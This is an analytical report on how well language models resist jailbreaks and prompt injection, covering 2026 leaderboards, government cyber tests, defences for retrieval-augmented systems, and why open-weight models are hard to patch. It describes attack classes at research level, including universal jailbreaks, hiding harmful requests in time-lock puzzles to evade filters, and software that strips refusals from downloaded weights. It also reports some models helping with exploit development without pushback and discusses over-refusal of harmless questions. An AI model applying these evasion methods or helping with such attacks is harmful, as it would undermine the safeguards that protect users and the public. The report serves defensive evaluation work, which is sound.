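A model can get an attack success rate of zero by refusing everything. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces a safety index meant to avoid this problem by measuring how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with the company's own test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. It is most useful to operators whose users, such as chemists, ask legitimate questions on sensitive subjects. But a combined score can hide a serious weakness, so readers worried about misuse need to see the adversarial result separately.

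Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker the same month. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that it covers 17 benchmarks, including one for prompt injection. On that benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts least often against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon (2.3%) and most often against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (94.3%). Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

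These scores depend heavily on the limit of 15 attacks. If the attacks were independent and equally strong, a single one would succeed about 17% of the time on Nemotron, 7% on Kimi and 0.2% on Gemini. The models stay in the same order, but a company that expects one hostile web page faces a much lower risk than one that expects a determined attacker.

These injection rates do not measure jailbreaks, because a model that follows a third party's hidden instructions may still refuse a user who asks for help with a weapon. iAfrica mentions that safeguards against chemical and biological harm weaken under sustained pressure, a result closer to misuse.

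### What governments have tested

Government testers at CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, did not stop it from helping to develop software exploits as an agent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model also helped with offensive cyber operations "without pushback". This is arguably a worse sign than a high attack success rate, because testers didn't need a jailbreak to get the model's help.

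The institutes mainly measured what the models can do. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5. Unlike a jailbreak test, the institutes' assessment gives a rough idea of how much harm a model could do in cybersecurity if it complied. It does not report how often a jailbreak would work in biology or chemistry.

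### Closed models under the same kind of attack

FAR.AI compared four closed models in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which announced the results, defines a universal jailbreak as a reusable attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI measures a model's robustness by the estimated cost of finding such an attack with its own tools.

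The tools recombine more than 60 publicly documented techniques. Each model faced 1,000 attacks that the software assembled at random and 500 that experts guided, according to the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model* (2026).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
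|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

About one in 16 random attacks worked as a universal jailbreak on Grok, compared with more than three in four expert-guided attacks. A skilled attacker would therefore need to search less than the low prices imply.

Finding no universal jailbreaks for Claude and GPT is strong evidence, but only about attacks of this kind. If 0.3% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, a set of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time. FAR.AI held back some attacks and does not present the result as proof of security. All four developers have since released newer models.

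Leading models look much closer together on other leaderboards. On F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, which measure vulnerability to common attacks, the models in fourth to tenth place score between 93.2 and 89.2. These averages make differences that matter to an attacker look small. If one attack in 100 works on one model and one in 10,000 works on another, the models would score 99 and 99.99 out of 100, but the attacker would need about 100 times as many tries on the second.

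### Openness, effort and missing classifiers

Keeping the weights private does not make a model hard to jailbreak, as the results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other developers already run defences against each class. If so, the difference between the four closed models comes mostly from how much effort their developers put into defending them.

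Developers' effort on safety probably explains part of the spread among open models as well. Chang and colleagues link high multi-turn attack success rates to developers who put capability first. Mistral states in its documentation that Large-2 has no moderation mechanisms, and Meta expects developers who use Llama to add safeguards suited to their purpose. Google, by contrast, described rigorous safety work on Gemma. But Chang and colleagues infer these priorities from technical reports. The models also differ in size, and the three smallest, Gemma, Phi-4 and GPT-OSS, had three of the four lowest multi-turn rates. An attack on a model with one billion parameters may fail because the model loses track of the conversation.

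The safeguards that FAR.AI tested on closed models include filters and monitors as well as refusal training. Let a be the attack success rate of the model alone, and c the share of those successes that the surrounding classifiers stop. The rate that an outside tester sees is

a_service = a × (1 − c)

A closed model's score is a poor measure of its refusal training, because the service may also use classifiers to stop attacks. A service that fails on 1% of requests might run a model that fails on 1% with no classifiers, or a model that fails on 90% with classifiers that stop almost 99% of the successful attacks. Comparing its score with that of an open model running without classifiers is therefore an unfair test of who trained the better refusals, but it is fair for somebody choosing which to use.

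The cleanest way to measure c is to run the same weights with and without the classifiers. CL Security Labs reports such a comparison for a model with 405 billion parameters. The model failed none of the tests through a hosting company's shared service, which filters requests, and 26.6% of them through a dedicated connection without the filter. The filter accounts for the whole difference on those tests. This is a single result from a little-known source, and a filter that blocked everything would also produce 0%, so the comparison needs to be repeated with harmless requests included.

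Missing classifiers are a weaker excuse for DeepSeek's result, because FAR.AI attacked the model through DeepSeek's official API, where the company could have added filters. Any filters it had failed to stop the attacks. The API also let the tester write the start of the model's response, which a host can forbid.

The evidence is not enough to estimate what percentage of the gap comes from each cause. That would require testing leading closed models without their classifiers and open models with equally good classifiers. Developer effort seems to affect the scores more than whether the weights are public, since scores vary so much within both the closed and the open groups. Openness matters more after the test, when a user can run the model without the classifiers that produced its good score.

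### Retrieved text and the testers' interests

The Cisco and FAR.AI tests attack models through the user's prompts, sometimes with control of the system message or the start of the response. Gray Swan's injection benchmark and two of Ubicloud's add outside text to the input, but that text contains hostile instructions. Only the retrieval benchmarks measure how often ordinary documents, such as harmless Wikipedia pages, weaken a model's refusals of harmful questions, so an operator of a RAG system can't predict that rate from any of these other scores.

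Many of the testers also have a commercial interest in their results. Chang and colleagues used Cisco's own testing product, and their paper recommends that organisations adopt "advanced AI security solutions". Gray Swan, F5 and Mindgard are also in the security business. Alarming results help these companies find customers, whereas a cloud vendor such as Ubicloud may have more to gain from reassuring ones. FAR.AI is a nonprofit, but it promotes its own minimum standard for safeguards, which looks more necessary when models fail.

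Nvidia is involved in both December trackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis built a list of risks written by Nvidia and Microsoft into its index. Gray Swan developed 12 of its benchmarks with Nvidia, though it says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. An Nvidia model came last in the injection results, which gives some support to that claim.

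A company with a commercial interest can still measure accurately. Cisco published results for each model and technique, so readers can check its averages and see that "2 to 10 times" is overstated. Any tester's score deserves less trust when the tester withholds the number of attempts, the definition of success or the judge's error rate.

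## Defences for models that read outside text

An operator can apply defences when a request arrives, when documents are retrieved, while the model generates its response, or before the user sees that response. When someone downloads the model's weights, the only defences that come with them are those added through training.

### Checking the request before any search

Checking the user's request before retrieval takes less compute than any later check. Nawal and colleagues took 577 pairs of harmful requests and web pages and gave Llama Guard 3 only the requests. It flagged 97.1% of them and none of 488 trivia questions. Retrieval weakens refusals even when the user asks in plain words, so checking the request first could stop much of that harm.

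The requests were all undisguised, however. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Llama Guard missed most of the successful cipher attacks on Llama. Trivia questions are also a much easier test of false alarms than a chemist's question about a toxic compound.

A model may decline to search the web for a harmful request. Nawal and colleagues gave 11 models harmful requests, told them to consult the web and provided an optional tool for fetching pages. Qwen2.5-3B used the tool for 85.1% of the requests, Llama-3.1-8B for 54.7% and the closed o4-mini for 1.4%. The open-weight Granite-3.1-8B used it for only 5.4%, so developers can evidently train open-weight models to use it rarely for such requests too.

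Blocking unsafe search queries reduces harmful output much less than blocking unsafe requests. Zhan and colleagues added a query filter to a 7-billion-parameter search agent that they had trained only for accuracy. The agent's rate of harmful output fell from 32.4% to 30.5% on one set of harmful requests and from 36.3% to 31.1% on another. The filter blocks the search, but the model can still answer, presumably from what it learned in training.

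### Screening the documents

Nawal and colleagues also had Llama Guard 3 classify 1,498 web pages by their content alone. It flagged 18.8% of the pages that opposed the harmful request and 39.4% of those that fully answered it. Three quarters of all the pages passed. A better page classifier would still pass many of the pages that weaken refusals, because their content is harmless.

Removing the unsafe documents barely reduced the search agent's harmful output either. Zhan and colleagues found that the rate fell from 32.4% to 31.7% on one set and from 36.3% to 35.2% on the other. This fits An and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, where most unsafe answers came with harmless documents.

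Cutting each page down to its most relevant passages does not make the output less harmful, because those passages include the text that causes the harm. When Nawal and colleagues supplied only the passages that best matched the request, the mean harm score was still 0.88 points higher than with no page, about the same rise as with full pages.

Document screening may do more to help people with legitimate questions than to prevent harmful answers. Maskey and colleagues found that harmful passages can make a model refuse harmless questions, so removing those passages could reduce needless refusals.

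### What the guard should see

Retrieved documents can mislead guard classifiers as well as chat models. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Llama Guard and two gpt-oss models on 6,795 harmful requests. Each guard judged every request once alone and once with five Wikipedia paragraphs attached. On average, the verdict changed for 10.9% of requests, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong.

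If F is the share of verdicts that change and n is the share of those changes that go from right to wrong, the share of harmful requests that the guard misses rises by

F·n − F·(1 − n) = F(2n − 1)

With the paragraphs in its input, Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict on 24% of the harmful requests. About 90% of those changes were for the worse, so the share of harmful requests it missed rose by about 19 percentage points (0.24 × (0.90 − 0.10)). Even one document caused many changes, and adding more documents caused few further changes.

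The same guards also judged responses with and without the documents the responding model had used. Their verdicts changed in 8.4% of cases on average. People checked 150 of these changes and found that 64% were mistakes.

Harmless text seems to push guards towards a verdict of "safe". On 1,569 harmless requests that sound dangerous, most changes in verdict corrected false alarms. An operator who tested only harmless requests could mistake this for better judgment.

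She and her colleagues tried two remedies. Having gpt-oss-120B reason more reduced the share of changed verdicts by only about 0.5 percentage points for requests and 1.5 for responses. Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced changes in many cases, but for four of the five guards, a larger share of the remaining changes on requests were mistakes. A simpler remedy is to leave the documents out of the guard's input.

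The pair test by Nawal and colleagues supports this advice. They had hoped a guard would do better when given the request and the page together, since the harm comes from the combination. Llama Guard 3 caught 86.1% of the 577 pairs this way, with no false alarms on 488 harmless pairs, but it had caught 97.1% from the requests alone. It missed 21.8% of the pairs in which it had flagged the request but classified the page as safe.

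They then kept the pages and replaced each harmful request with a neutral request for a summary. The guard now flagged only 35.0% of the pairs. Some of that drop is appropriate, because nearly half of the pages opposed the harmful act, and blocking a summary of a safety warning would be a false alarm. The result for the pages that provided everything is more worrying, because the guard flagged 53.7% of them when it saw the page alone but only 42.2% when it also saw the neutral request.

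The neutral test measured only the guard's verdicts, so it does not show how often a model would write something harmful in reply. But when a user hides a harmful purpose behind an ordinary request, a request filter has nothing to detect, so the operator depends on the model and on a check of its response.

### Training an agent to search safely

Zhan and colleagues propose SafeSearch, a training method that uses reinforcement learning. They mixed 79,168 ordinary questions with 12,204 requests from WildTeaming, a dataset that includes many jailbreaks. Training on both at once is meant to avoid the loss of usefulness that often follows when developers add safety training afterwards.

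For an ordinary question, the agent earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a harmful request, a judge model assesses both the response and the search queries. Apart from a small penalty for bad formatting, the reward is

R = 0.5 × [ f + 0.01 × Σₜ 0.9ᵗ⁻¹ vₜ ]

Here f is −1.5 if the response is unsafe. If it is safe, f is a helpfulness score from 1 to 4, and a reply that explains the law or offers a safer alternative scores higher than a bare refusal. For each query t, vₜ is 1 for a safe query and −3.5 for an unsafe one, and the factor 0.9ᵗ⁻¹ gives later queries less weight.

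Suppose an agent makes a safe search and then an unsafe one, and writes a safe response with a helpfulness score of 3. Its reward is 0.5 × [3 + 0.01 × (1 − 3.15)], or about 1.49. It would have earned 1.51 with two safe searches, and it would have received about −0.76 with an unsafe response.

Removing the query reward made the agent clearly less safe, even though the reward is small. One possible reason is that training assigns the reward at the end of each query, which links it to the search it rewards. The table gives results for Qwen-2.5-7B. Helpfulness is the average score of the safe responses to requests from the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark (RRB).

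| Agent | Harmful, RRB | Harmful, StrongREJECT | Harmful, WildTeaming | Helpfulness, RRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.1% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 2.52 |
| Trained for accuracy only | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% | 2.55 |
| SafeSearch | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 2.69 |
| SafeSearch without the query reward | 8.9% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 2.42 |
| Reward only for safe responses | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.84 |

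A plain reward for safe responses made the agent about as safe as SafeSearch did, but its replies were much less helpful. The query reward therefore matters mainly to a developer who also wants helpful replies, because rewarding helpfulness without the query reward led to more harmful output.

SafeSearch did not make the agent worse at ordinary questions. The SafeSearch agent answered 54.9% of one set of trivia questions correctly, the same as the agent trained only for accuracy, and did slightly better on two harder sets. Much of the safety gain probably comes from searching less. On StrongREJECT, the SafeSearch agent searched in response to 4.9% of the harmful requests, compared with 68.6% for the agent trained only for accuracy.

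The method worked less well on a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B, which still gave harmful output for 14.3% of RRB requests and 48.9% of WildTeaming requests. The results for the larger model may overstate how well the method works, because the same judge model scored responses in both training and testing, and the WildTeaming test prompts come from the same dataset as the training prompts. The agents searched only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so their behaviour on the open web is unknown.

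### Retrieving examples of refusals

Retrieval can also strengthen refusals. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence built on a database of 50,000 harmful requests, each with a safe response. When a user sends a request, the system finds the four most similar examples and places them before the request. This is the defence used against many-shot jailbreaking, but with examples chosen to suit each request.

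The main attraction is that the operator can respond quickly to a newly reported jailbreak by adding examples of it to the database, without retraining the model. For two of the three new attacks that Chen and colleagues simulated, 8 to 16 examples were enough for the system to find examples of the right kind nearly every time, though the main tests used 100 per new attack.

The table gives average attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In the "fixed examples" column, every request gets the same few examples of refusals.

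| Attack | No defence | Fixed examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 34.9% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
| Many harmful examples | 45.4% | 20.3% | 7.4% |
| Attacking model that revises its prompts | 33.3% | 21.5% | 15.9% |
| Translation into Marathi (new) | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Published jailbreak called Skeleton Key (new) | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Harmful request nested in another task (new) | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |

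Protection was weakest against the attacking model, which writes a new prompt for each attempt, so its prompts may not resemble anything in the database. Protection also varied between models. Skeleton Key still succeeded 32.6% of the time on Qwen, down from 42.9%.

Chen and colleagues found that memory use rose from 30.3 to 59.5 gigabytes, mostly because of the model that compares requests, and that processing time in one test rose from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds. They nevertheless call the overhead negligible. A smaller comparison model would presumably use less memory. Scores for mathematics and general knowledge barely changed.

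The main experiments did not test whether the examples make a model refuse harmless questions on sensitive subjects more often. This seems a real possibility, since the examples most similar to a chemist's question may all be refusals. The experiments also did not combine the examples with ordinary retrieved documents. A RAG operator would need to know whether four refusals still have an effect when five relevant Wikipedia paragraphs follow them.

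### Training against disruption inside the model

Developers can also use adversarial training to make a model's refusals harder to bypass. An algorithm searches for a change that makes the model comply with a harmful request, then trains the model to refuse despite that change. The change can be a jailbreak prompt, but searching for prompts is slow. Newer methods instead alter the numbers that represent the input, or the activations in the model's middle layers.

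In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) start from the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described. Coalson and Hong found that six jailbreaks all tended to weaken activity along this direction, by up to 83%. Because losing this one direction is enough to make models comply, they want a model to learn several directions that can each produce a refusal alone.

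Their method works in ten rounds. Each round finds a direction that currently controls refusal, then trains the model to refuse while that direction and all the earlier ones are missing. If h is an activation and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions found so far, the model has to work with

h′ = h − QQᵀh

The training minimises

L = −log π_θ(r | x, h′) + λ · D_KL( π_original ‖ π_θ )

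The first term is small when the model gives the refusal r to a harmful request x with the directions missing. The divergence, measured on harmless requests, is small when the model still answers them as it did originally. The developer balances these two aims by setting the weight λ. On Gemma2-2B, raising λ from 0 to 2 increased the share of harmless requests answered from 40.8% to 94.5%, while attack success rose from 0.1% to 1.8%.

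After this training, Llama3-8B gave harmful responses to only 1% of requests even with all ten directions removed. When the researchers removed only the latest direction in each round of training, the harmful response rate reached 97%, because the model could keep relying on the earlier directions.

Coalson and Hong compared the method with four others on five open-weight models. The table shows their average results. The "sensitive" column covers harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and the last column covers ordinary instructions.

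| Training | Attack success | Sensitive prompts answered | Ordinary prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 28.4% | 92.4% | 98.4% |
| Recovery after a harmful opening | 11.1% | 58.8% | 96.8% |
| Altered input representations | 4.5% | 46.4% | 94.7% |
| Altered activations | 2.1% | 61.2% | 94.0% |
| One refusal direction removed | 3.3% | 59.6% | 94.2% |
| Several refusal directions removed | 1.6% | 79.6% | 97.5% |

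These results are strong, partly because the suffix search, the search for readable prompts and the attacking model all targeted the defended models directly. The difference between 1.6% and 2.1% is too small to be sure of. One disguise that reverses the order of words still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma2-9B, down from 82.0%.

None of the six attacks adds retrieved documents to the input. If documents weaken refusals by reducing activity along one direction, training several directions should help, but this would need testing.

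A detector can also use the model's internal signals without changing its weights. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) tests whether a detector trained on ordinary prompts can recognise a refusal that began to form but that the jailbreak suppressed. The detector's training data excludes jailbreaks, so the test on new ones is fair. But the data also excludes prompts longer than 400 tokens, and a question with several retrieved documents is usually much longer than that.

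### The cost in refused harmless requests

Every defence that Coalson and Hong compared made the models refuse more harmless requests. They report that their own models answered 88.5% of harmless prompts, but this figure averages prompts on sensitive subjects with ordinary ones. On the sensitive prompts alone, refusals rose from 7.6% to 20.4%. People who work on sensitive subjects would notice that increase far more than the small drop on ordinary instructions.

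The new method's advantage over the others on sensitive prompts may also be smaller than it looks. The test used only 50 of these prompts, and the new method was trained partly on 200 others from the same benchmark.

Over-refusal can be far worse when the documents contain harmful text. Maskey and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions in their test set, where most questions came with at least one harmful passage. They reduced this to 4.3% by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations while it writes. They calculated those numbers from the difference between harmless questions the model answered and those it refused. Qwen1.5-7B refused only 4.7% before steering and none afterwards.

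Steering a model away from refusal closely resembles suppressing its refusal direction, which makes models comply with harmful requests. Maskey and colleagues say that legitimate refusals remain, but their main results include rates only for harmless questions. They also used part of the test set to choose the steering strength. An operator should not use this steering before measuring how the model responds to harmful questions.

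Some of the 53.4% may not be over-refusal. The instructions limited the model to the supplied passages, so a model given only harmful passages could fairly reply that they did not answer a harmless question. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had a judge label the reason for each refusal, and the judge agreed with people 85% of the time. The same labels would show how many of these refusals came from caution rather than a lack of information.

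### Checking the response

A response filter can catch harm that earlier checks missed, including content the model added from its own knowledge. Nawal and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 each harmful request and the model's response and counted a flagged response as a refusal. For models that fetched a relevant page, attack success fell from 46.4% to 5.1%. Without retrieval, it fell from 24.6% to 3.6%.

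Xu and colleagues found that the filter stopped 89% of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded with retrieval, and 85% without it. More harmful output still got through with retrieval because more attacks succeeded before filtering. When the model fetched the page before it saw the harmful request, 4.3% got past the filter.

The filter's false-positive rate was 21% to 25% with retrieval and 7% to 9% without. Every request in this test was harmful. A false positive was a response that the main judge had not counted as harmful, such as safe advice or a refusal that mentioned the subject. Replacing such a response with a refusal does little harm. The rate for legitimate questions could be quite different, and an operator would have to measure it separately.

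The best use of filters is to check the request alone before retrieval, then check the response together with the request but without the documents. If the two checks made independent mistakes, they would cut attack success on plain requests from 46.4% to about 0.15% (0.464 × 0.029 × 0.11). The real figure would probably be higher, because both checks used the same classifier, which may well misjudge a request and its response for the same reason.

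Filters do not replace training, since a neutral request can pass the first filter and an unfamiliar disguise may pass both. Safety prompts restore some lost refusals, and filtering the training data limits what the model can add, but neither stops a model that complies with harmful requests from using harmful text in its context.

The table compares the defences tested here. "Operator" means whoever runs the system.

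| Defence | Who can apply it | Measured benefit | Cost or weakness | Survives download? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request screening | Operator | Flagged 97.1% of plain harmful requests | Misses disguised or neutral requests | No |
| Page screening | Operator | Flagged 18.8% of opposing and 39.4% of enabling pages | Lets most relevant pages through | No |
| Judging request and page together | Operator | Caught 86.1% of pairs with a harmful request | Caught 35.0% with a neutral request; less effective than the request alone | No |
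| SafeSearch | Developer, or anyone able to train the model | Cut harmful output from 32.4% to 2.2% on one test (7B model) | Needs training; weaker on a 3B model | Yes, unless someone retrains or edits the weights |
| Safety context retrieval | Operator | Cut success of a new jailbreak from 53.4% to 20.4% | Nearly twice the memory, 66% more time; over-refusal not measured | Only if the user runs the database too |
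| Adversarial and representation-level training | Developer, or anyone able to train the model | Cut average attack success from 28.4% to between 1.6% and 11.1% | Sensitive harmless prompts answered fell from 92.4% to between 46.4% and 79.6% | Yes, unless someone retrains or edits the weights |
| Steering against over-refusal | Operator with access to the weights | Cut refusals of harmless questions from 53.4% to 4.3% | May weaken refusals of harmful questions | No, unless built into the weights |
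| Response screening | Operator | Cut attack success from 46.4% to 5.1% | 21% to 25% false positives, measured on harmful requests | No |

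## Why a released model is hard to patch

Someone will eventually find a jailbreak that gets past a model's defences. A developer that hosts the model can then fix it for every user at once, but if the developer has published the weights, the fix reaches only people who choose to install the new version.

### The repair cycle, step by step

The table compares patching two copies of the same model after someone posts a new jailbreak on a public forum. One copy is on the developer's servers and the other is on a user's own computer.

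| Step | Copy on the developer's servers | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Logs show similar prompts arriving, and staff can trace them to accounts | The developer sees nothing unless someone reports the jailbreak |
| Block | Staff update a filter and close accounts | Whoever runs the copy decides whether it has a filter |
| Retrain | The developer trains the model to refuse the jailbreak | The developer can do the same with its own copy |
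| Replace | Every user's next request goes to the new version | The old version keeps working for anyone who keeps it |

Retraining is the only step that works equally well for both copies, but it takes effect only for users who then replace their old version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer of open-weight models cannot guarantee that they will. Ordinary software has a similar problem, but its patches usually protect the person who installs them, whereas a patch that strengthens a model's refusals mostly protects other people. A user who wants harmful help therefore has good reason not to install it.

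There are some substitutes for the missing steps. Hosting platforms can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual misuse, though not to someone who finds a copy elsewhere. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI, suggests monitoring similar hosted models for misuse and checking altered versions that people publish. Developers can also build a hidden fingerprint into the weights, which helps trace copies but does not repair them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for better tracing tools because prevention alone is unreliable once weights are public.

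The developer's last chance to fix a flaw in every copy therefore comes before release. Security partners tested GLM-5.3 first, then more people got access, including through an API, and finally the weights became public. Until then, the developer could still have carried out all four steps in the table.

A company can patch a model it hosts, but it still has to do so. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was running on DeepSeek's own servers when FAR.AI bypassed its safeguards with an unmodified jailbreak written for an earlier model.

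### Why blocking one prompt leaves its class open

A filter that recognises a posted jailbreak blocks that text and close copies, but many other texts exploit the same weakness. For example, a role-play prompt with ten possible settings, ten characters and ten reasons for asking has 1,000 versions.

Training on examples from a whole class of attack works better, since a model can learn to refuse versions it has never seen. The model may still be vulnerable to other classes. Claude v1.3, for example, refused every role-play attack but answered encoded requests.

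### Testing against attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence on a fixed collection of published jailbreaks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that these prompts worked on earlier models but were not written to defeat the new defence. A low success rate may therefore show only that the defence handles old attacks. In the paper's own tests, people and automated methods adapted their attacks to each defence, and fully or substantially broke 12 well-known ones.

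In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works, sees what fails and tries again. A fair test of a filter, for example, would let the attacker reword a blocked prompt until it passes or the budget runs out. The result should include that budget, because a defence that fails after an hour is much weaker than one that fails after a month.

The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 6.7% chance of success, and at least one of 50 would succeed about 97% of the time. A host can notice the failed attempts and close the account, but someone with a downloaded copy can keep trying in private indefinitely and may then use the successful prompt on a hosted copy of the same model.

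### A theorem about prompts

Some theoretical work suggests that no amount of patching could remove every jailbreak. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before the model receives a prompt. Safety training makes α small. A prompt s then changes the balance by Bayes' rule:

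odds of P₋ after s = [α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

If the attacker writes sentences that P₋ would be much more likely to produce than P₊, the second factor grows with each sentence. Let β be a lower bound on the average increase in its logarithm per sentence. The theorem guarantees that a prompt of

n = (1/β) · [ log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 ]

sentences exists that brings the model's average behaviour to within ε of the bad component's level or lower, on a scale from −1 to 1.

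From tests on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues give possible values of 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. If log(1/α) = 18 (so α is about 1.5 in 100 million), β = 5 and ε = 0.1, then n = (18 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5, or about 4.3 sentences. Safety training lengthens the guaranteed prompt slowly, since making α a million times smaller would add only about 2.8 sentences.

The same approach gives the extra text an attacker needs to overcome some common defences. A safety prompt from the operator lengthens the attacker's prompt by an amount roughly proportional to the safety prompt's length. Choosing the best-behaved of N responses adds only log(N)/β sentences, which is less than one for N = 100 and β = 5. In a conversation, the model's earlier refusals increase the total amount the attacker has to write.

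The paper's abstract applies the result to any behaviour with a non-zero probability, but the theorem also assumes that the bad component behaves badly on average after every prompt, and that its text remains distinguishable from the good component's however long the text gets. A harmful answer that occasionally appears by chance need not come from such a component. If filtering has removed the facts an answer needs, there may be no component that reliably supplies them.

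Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-2-13B-Chat. They could not extract a real bad component, so they trained a second copy to behave badly and used its text as the prompt. The chat model began behaving badly after about three sentences, close to their estimate, and a default safety prompt delayed this by about one sentence. But they tested for disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are much easier to produce than accurate technical help.

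The theorem doesn't cover guard classifiers, account closures, or how hard it is to find such a prompt without a badly behaved copy of the model to write it. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could protect a well-trained model. A host can enforce that limit, but the developer of a downloaded model cannot.

### Theorems about filters

If a model can always be prompted into bad behaviour, a host could try to catch the prompts with a filter. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no efficient prompt filter can work. Their proof hides a harmful request behind a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The solution to the puzzle is

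r^(2^t) mod n, where n = p × q

Here p and q are prime numbers that only the puzzle's maker knows. The maker can reduce the exponent to 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1) and finish quickly. Anyone else is thought to need t squarings, one after the other.

Take p = 3, q = 11, t = 10 and r = 2. The maker finds that 1,024 mod 20 is 4, and so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Someone who knows only that n = 33 has to square ten times, reducing by 33 each time, to get the same 16. (With numbers this small anyone could find p and q, so a real puzzle uses enormous primes and a very large t.)

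In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The encrypted request looks like random numbers, which the attacker uses to choose the words of an innocent-looking prompt. The model recovers the numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle in time, and without the solution it cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

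The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the prompt filter has far less computing time than the model and cannot use the model's internals. If the model shares a secret with the attacker or publishes an encryption key, the proof extends to filters with more computing time, but then the model is cooperating with the attacker.

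A further theorem, on filters that check responses, describes a model whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can separate from harmless ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The proof uses an artificial standard of harm. Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, as in plain instructions for making a weapon. They are concerned with outputs whose harm is hard to see, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers.

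These proofs show that such models can exist. Ball and colleagues concede that the models may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before, citing a flaw in Ethereum contracts that let attackers steal over $60 million in 2016. In cipher tests by Xu and colleagues, a guard that reads activations did better than one that reads text, which fits Ball and colleagues' emphasis on access to internals. Still, operators need not accept the conclusion that external filters cannot achieve safety, because the proofs rule out a guarantee that covers every model but don't measure how much harder a filter makes it to attack a real one.

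### Hosted models that held out

The hosted versions of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each withstood 1,500 attacks in FAR.AI's July 2026 search for universal jailbreaks. This does not contradict the theorems, because a suitable prompt may exist even if a search through known techniques, on a limited budget and against a service with classifiers, never finds it. In practice, what matters is how much effort it takes to find one.

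Patching a hosted model further raises the cost of each harmful answer, which is the cost of finding a universal jailbreak divided by the number of harmful answers it produces before it stops working. Suppose finding one costs $14,000, roughly the lower bound that FAR.AI estimated for the two models. If the host blocks the jailbreak after 100 answers, each one has cost $140. Nobody can block it on a downloaded model, so after 100,000 answers the cost has fallen to 14 cents each. (Both answer counts are invented.) Sharing the jailbreak spreads the cost over more people with either kind of model, but on a hosted model it also helps the host find and block the jailbreak.

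### Removing refusals altogether

A person with the weights may not need a jailbreak. In May 2026 the Financial Times (FT) reported on software that removes refusals from downloaded models. The FT removed them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to its report, which The Irish Times carried as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. In tests with the AI safety group Alice, altered models answered prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. The report doesn't say whether the technical answers were correct.

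The software's author said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He has a motive to report large numbers, and one person can download a model many times. But other evidence also suggests that such models are common. CBS News searched for a popular label for them on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found more than 8,000 results.

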